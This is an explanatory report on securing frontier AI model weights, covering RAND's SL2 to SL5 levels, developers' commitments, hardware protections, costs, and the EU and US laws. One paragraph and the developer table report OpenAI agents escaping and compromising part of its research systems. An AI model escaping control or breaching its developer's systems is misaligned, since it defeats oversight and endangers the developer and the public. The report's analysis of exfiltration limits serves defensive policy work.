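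The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with hacking or biological weapons, and with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, reasoning that one company's security does little good if its rivals leak equally dangerous models. They don't show that Google itself had reached those levels.

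OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 also required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. xAI's framework of the same year aimed only to stop thieves without state backing, and xAI wrote that it had already achieved this. Meta promised to limit access to its riskiest models and protect them against hacking. For the most dangerous class, it promised this only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which would allow Meta to reject a defence as too expensive.

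The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a general comparison of companies' safety practices, found other gaps in these frameworks. Meta's was relatively comprehensive, but its threshold for action was too high and it did not make clear who makes decisions. xAI's had numerical thresholds but did not specify what the company would do when a model crossed one. xAI and Z.ai had begun to share more about how they assess risk, which is useful but reveals little about who can copy their weights.

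OpenAI has been frank about its agents' escape in July. Its policy proposals in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draw on the incident to argue that governments should require developers, and companies that host models, to secure the systems they control. Unlike Anthropic's appendix, however, OpenAI's account of this one incident does not describe how well the company guards its weights.

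The next table separates what each developer has promised from what it reports about itself and what outsiders have found.

| Developer | Promise | Its own account | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Ten controls, six with secret caveats; cannot stop states | Reportedly at or just below SL3 |
| OpenAI | Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | Its own agents compromised part of its research systems | Reportedly at or just below SL3 |
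| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4 recommended, depending on the model's abilities | Unclear how far it follows its recommendations | Ding copied Google's documents for almost a year undetected |
| Meta | Limited access and protection against theft for its riskiest models | Unclear | Recipients leaked LLaMA in 2023, but nobody is known to have broken into Meta |
| xAI | To stop thieves without a state's support | Wrote in 2025 that it had done so | Unclear |
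| Chinese developers | Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments | Z.ai has shared more about its risk assessments | Unclear |

A developer whose security is labelled "unclear" may still protect its models well. Google has spent decades defending itself against state hackers and may protect its weights better than Anthropic does, but the Financial Times story, as other outlets relayed it, rated only Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence on Google and Meta is also old, and neither case involved a break-in at the servers that held the weights.

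Chinese developers that publish models still need to protect their unreleased models and training methods. If a Chinese company trains a model too dangerous to publish, its security will matter as much as an American company's. Outsiders currently have little basis for judging Chinese companies' security.

### Who has tested the defences?

Outside reviews of a developer's safety often rely on what the developer has written. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was based only on the internal version of the August report. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments but cannot detect a misconfigured server. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication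 process. METR expects different terms in future.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also have requested an outside review of the August report. According to thezvi, it had not done so when the report came out.

Bug bounty programmes test the defences themselves. In October Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal messages through other firms' software after failing, by Anthropic's account, to break into the company's own. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that bug hunters used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI's product in September. Both cases are better evidence than a written policy because someone tried to get in. But a bug hunter usually stops after finding a flaw and reports it, whereas a thief would use it to look for a way to the weights.

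A closer test of SL3 would give ten professionals several months and up to $1 million, as in RAND's OC3 category, and ask them to copy a harmless file the size of a model out of the servers that hold the weights. Only a few managers would know about the exercise, so the security team would respond as it would to a real thief. One success would reveal a gap that the company could fix, but failures would be harder to interpret. If ten independent teams all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

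## What would keep out a state, and who would require it?

A developer that passed such a test could keep out criminal groups, but probably not an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study listed the measures needed to stop a state. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on computer design, counts 167 of them. Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures in the levels below it.

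SL2 amounts to thorough business practice. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps them on servers rather than laptops, and makes staff log in with physical security keys. But the whole development team may have access to the weights. RAND did not include insiders among the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

| Route still open at SL2 | What blocks or narrows it | Level |
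|---|---|---|
| A researcher copies weights she is allowed to use | Software that lets her work with the weights but not read them out | SL3 |
| A thief finds a forgotten copy | A few central copies, with several people's approval for each new one | SL3 |
| An attacker uses a flaw that got a fix last week | Critical fixes on main systems within 7 days instead of 21 | SL3 |
| A spy gets a job or bribes an employee | Screening every six months, then closer monitoring | SL3 and SL4 |
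| A cloud company's technician reads the weights from memory | Machines shared with nobody else, then decryption only inside sealed hardware | SL3 and SL4 |
| A thief with several stolen accounts approves his own malicious code overnight | At least 24 hours between proposing a change and accepting it | SL4 |
| A supplier's chip or program has a back door | Audits, then only products made in-house or recommended by a highly reliable source | SL4 and SL5 |
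| A state breaks in with many zero-days | More independent layers of defence and a cap on outgoing data built into the hardware | SL3 to SL5 |

### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3, researchers use the weights through approved functions, such as one that takes in text and returns text, instead of getting the file itself. A researcher who needs to run her own code on the weights can use a server that lets out very little data or a guarded room with no network connection. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the server, 50 to use the room and 20 to make copies of the weights.

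RAND's example for the restricted server allows each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to steal a 1-terabyte model, or about five if she could compress it to a sixteenth of its size. But RAND suggests up to 50 such accounts, and a thief who controlled all of them could take the compressed model in under six weeks. Together, the accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, far more than the 1 per cent of the weights that RAND gives as a sensible yearly limit. A developer that copied the example without checking the total would have a weak defence.

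SL4 puts the weights in a physically separate installation. The cables physically limit outgoing data to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, so even an attacker who controls every computer inside cannot send more. Software inside the installation constantly tests the isolation by attempting to break out. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with state hackers.

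A popular product would find it hard to stay under that cap. For a 2-terabyte model, the cap allows 100 gigabytes a year, and the busy service described earlier sends out about 11,000 times as much plain text. RAND would let a developer apply the cap to each server instead of the whole data centre, which raises the total allowance. But a thief who controlled many servers could then take a different piece of the model from each.

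At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model serves users. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. Armed guards protect the site, nobody enters alone, and staff inspect the machines about once a week for drill holes and replaced cables. If someone loses an encryption key, the data it protects is permanently lost, because an attacker could exploit any method for recovering it.

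Even these limits look high now that thieves may be able to compress a model more. A 2-terabyte model compressed to a sixteenth of its size takes up 125 gigabytes. A thief could move that much out in 15 months within the SL4 allowance and in two and a half months within the SL5 one, although at SL5 the thief would also have to deceive the people who approve each transfer.

RAND also requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a chance *q* of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating all *n* is *q*^*n*. If *q* is 30 per cent, that is 9 per cent for two layers, 0.8 per cent for four and 0.007 per cent for eight. Real layers are rarely this independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw, such as a back door in a chip that every layer uses, defeats them all, no number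 of layers can bring the risk below 1 per cent.

### Has anyone built it?

RAND judged in 2024 that the products and methods then available could not protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years, or until about 2029. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues estimated that a company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies.

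Those are estimates of what companies could do if they tried. Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly at or just below SL3 in December 2026, two and a half years after RAND defined the levels. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites experts who still think commercial products cannot protect an internet-connected system from a state.

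Most of the progress towards SL5 has been in planning rather than building. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chips. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, which suggests interest but doesn't commit either company to building anything.

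RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) adds a design for SL5 sites that would run models but not train them. Links called data diodes would carry data in only one direction between separate parts of the site. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

Confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, is further along. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that it was the next important step, though it was not ready for everyday use. By July 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring it to services for users, as were Amazon and Anthropic. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also warn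 that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to get data out, which current chips do nothing to prevent.

Protection during training is further behind, because most of this work covers only finished models. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for models in service and left training to later research. Someone who can't steal the model from the servers that answer users might instead steal a checkpoint saved during training.

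### Sealed hardware

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which use a key to sign or decrypt messages but never reveal it. RAND proposed a similar device for model weights in 2024. Gekker and colleagues describe it in more detail and call it a "secure weight module".

The developer would load the weights once into memory that nothing outside the device can read. Fixed circuits would compute the answer to each question, and only the answer would leave the device. The device would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an attacker could not instruct it to copy its memory. If someone drilled into the case, sensors would make the device erase its contents. Before loading any weights, the developer could also demand cryptographic proof that the device was genuine.

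Nobody has built the complete module, and Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for a case that could resist a state, and suggest a target of less than 10 per cent loss of speed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a simpler device, a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They proposed it for checking compliance with treaties, but it would also hinder a thief in a data centre.

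The chip company Taalas already sells something that sounds similar, a chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* calls this "a true physical moat" around the model, which overstates the protection against states. The factory that makes the chip must receive the weights, and a state with good microscopes might read them from a stolen chip. Taalas's aim is speed, about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, and its first chip runs a small Llama model that anyone can download. The owner also cannot change the model without making new chips.

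Even a perfect module would let answers out, so a customer could still use them for distillation. It would not protect training methods either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes of attack on those methods, compared with the 38 RAND listed for model weights.

### What strict security costs

Researchers would first notice the loss of familiar tools. According to RAND, popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings reads the weights directly, which breaks the rules even at SL3. At SL4, the standard machine learning platforms would probably fail a security review because they depend on so much outside code. A developer would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

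SL4 also bars third parties from accessing the weights or entering the installation that holds them. Outside testers could still query the model through an interface, but they could not do safety research that requires the weights.

RAND also doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4, so a developer could no longer run its best model on whatever computers it could rent. At SL5, training one model across several sites might also be impossible. No one could connect an outside device to the isolated network to make a repair, even if the service was down.

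Few estimates give the cost in money. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, which is 250 people in a company of 5,000. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. Its writers also worked on RAND's 2024 study and take the threat seriously.

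The research time lost to strict security may matter more than the money spent on it. Suppose strict security slows a developer's research by 5 per cent, or 0.6 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. On this measure alone, the security is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points (0.6 / 6). If it slows research by 20 per cent, it has to cut that chance by more than 40 points.

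Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly about it. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data. Some considered the caps extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others considered them useless and very harmful to ordinary work.

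The calculation includes only the developer's own loss. IFP points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, so it will spend less on security than would be best for everyone. A company that tightens security before its rivals also pays the full cost and slows down while they do not. These incentives favor shared rules over leaving each company to decide.

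### Can strict security wait?

Companies could limit these costs by applying strict security only to the models that need it. The SL5 Task Force's main example is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling the model's answers, so it would lose less by disconnecting the model from the internet. It could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres.

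This makes sense, and developers already protect their older models less. But a company can't also postpone the preparation. Shielded buildings and new chips take years, and a chip maker is unlikely to redesign a product that is about to go on sale. If a company learns only after training how capable a model is, a spy could copy it before the company switches to SL5, even if the switch takes only six months, as the Task Force aims for.

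IFP suggests that the US government first build small pilot sites, which could also take in such a model in an emergency. Moving the model there would protect it from then on, but would not help if someone had already copied it.

Governments could also pay some of the cost and share what they know. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is trying to recruit an AI company's employee long before the company does. Gekker and colleagues report that no commercial testing team can fully imitate the best state hackers, so a company that wants to know whether it has reached SL5 needs government hackers to attack it. IFP proposes that these attacks take place every quarter, use real zero-days and include attempts to enter the company's buildings.

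Gekker and colleagues also propose deterring theft by announcing in advance that it would bring sanctions and diplomatic penalties. They think the United States can usually identify who is behind a major cyberattack, but finds it harder to prove this in public. Deterrence also fails if the developer never notices the theft. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that would profit from several of the recommendations. Their case for government testers is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

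### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to reach SL4 or SL5. The existing rules set vague standards, make companies publish their plans, or cover only certain customers.

| Rule | Who must do what | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must give the model and its physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
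| US export rule on weights, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Exporters of the weights of the largest closed models needed a licence | The Commerce Department | Fines, and prison for deliberate violations |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and follow that plan | The attorney general; an emergency office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
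| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US defence procurement | Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon must meet the security terms in their contracts | The Pentagon | Mainly loss of the contract |

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. It applies to models above a certain level of risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is above that level. The requirement for "adequate" security leaves a lot open, so the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing, which is roughly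 the range SL3 covers. They must also limit access to the weights, have outside experts test their security, and report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days.

The Code exempts a model from these security measures if a more capable one is free to download. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 and show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

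The Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which is enough to affect its decisions. It is less certain whether the AI Office can tell good security from a good description of it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, say that the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures, but that governments struggle to provide the expertise and money needed to enforce the Act on AI agents. Judging a data centre's defences also requires scarce experts.

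The Act also applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The SL5 Task Force most wants to protect this kind of model.

The American export rule came closest to treating weights as a weapon. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and set security conditions for storing them abroad. Open-weight models were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule would have made developers more careful about where they kept copies abroad, but it would have done little against theft from a data centre in the United States, because spies would have ignored the licence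 requirement.

The Commerce Department can still apply export law to individual models, as it did to two of Anthropic's in June 2026. That order restricted who could use the models but did not specify how Anthropic should protect the weights.

California's law mainly requires developers to be honest about their security. A developer could comply by publishing a plan to stop only amateurs and then following it. The law applies to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, for which a $1 million fine is small. Developers must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report it, so California could remain unaware of the most serious kind of theft.

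Gekker and colleagues cite Section 1627 of the 2026 defence bill, which proposed security requirements for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. In December 2025 Congress passed a version that requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and include it in contracts. This could become a serious standard for companies that want military work, but it would not apply to developers that don't sell to the Pentagon.

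### Promises, regulation or government sites?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. A company can adopt a new defence as soon as it works, while a law may fix details that soon go out of date. If a legislature had copied RAND's example of 1 gigabyte per researcher into a statute in 2024, the compression results of 2026 would already have weakened the rule. Companies also know their own systems, and some customers will pay for better security. Confidential computing uses hardware to prove to customers what code is running, which can help a company win their business.

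Customers mainly want to protect their own data, and few would pay extra to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. Voluntary effort has brought two of the richest developers to about SL3 at best. There is little reason to expect it to produce SL5, which costs far more and mostly benefits other people.

Regulation would keep the first developer to tighten security from falling behind, because every frontier developer would have to meet the same level. Regulators could also require on-site inspections. Gekker and colleagues point to nuclear power in the United States, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at every reactor site. An inspector based at an AI company could check whether the egress limit works and whether old checkpoints still exist, which a published plan can't show.

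Critics of regulation say companies will aim to pass the inspection instead of stopping thieves, and that an American rule would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. The first danger is real, and the best protection against it is to have testers try to steal a dummy file. The second objection is weaker at SL3, because Anthropic and OpenAI are already close to that level. A legal minimum there would place little burden on them and would mostly affect rivals with worse security. The objection is much stronger at SL5, because the rules would change how researchers work every day.

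The argument for government-run sites at SL5 is that some of the necessary powers belong only to states. A company cannot run counterintelligence operations abroad, and its background checks are much weaker than those for a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough. IFP proposes that the government own the sites and run them in partnership with companies, like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

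Government ownership does not guarantee security. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, worked at one of those laboratories, and if the reports of December 2026 are right, hackers have broken into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. A few large sites would also be obvious targets and would give the government that owned them great power over the models inside. Starting with small pilots, as IFP proposes, is therefore better than moving every frontier model at once. The pilots would show how much SL5 slows people down, which nobody knows yet, before a government spent tens of billions or made the level compulsory.
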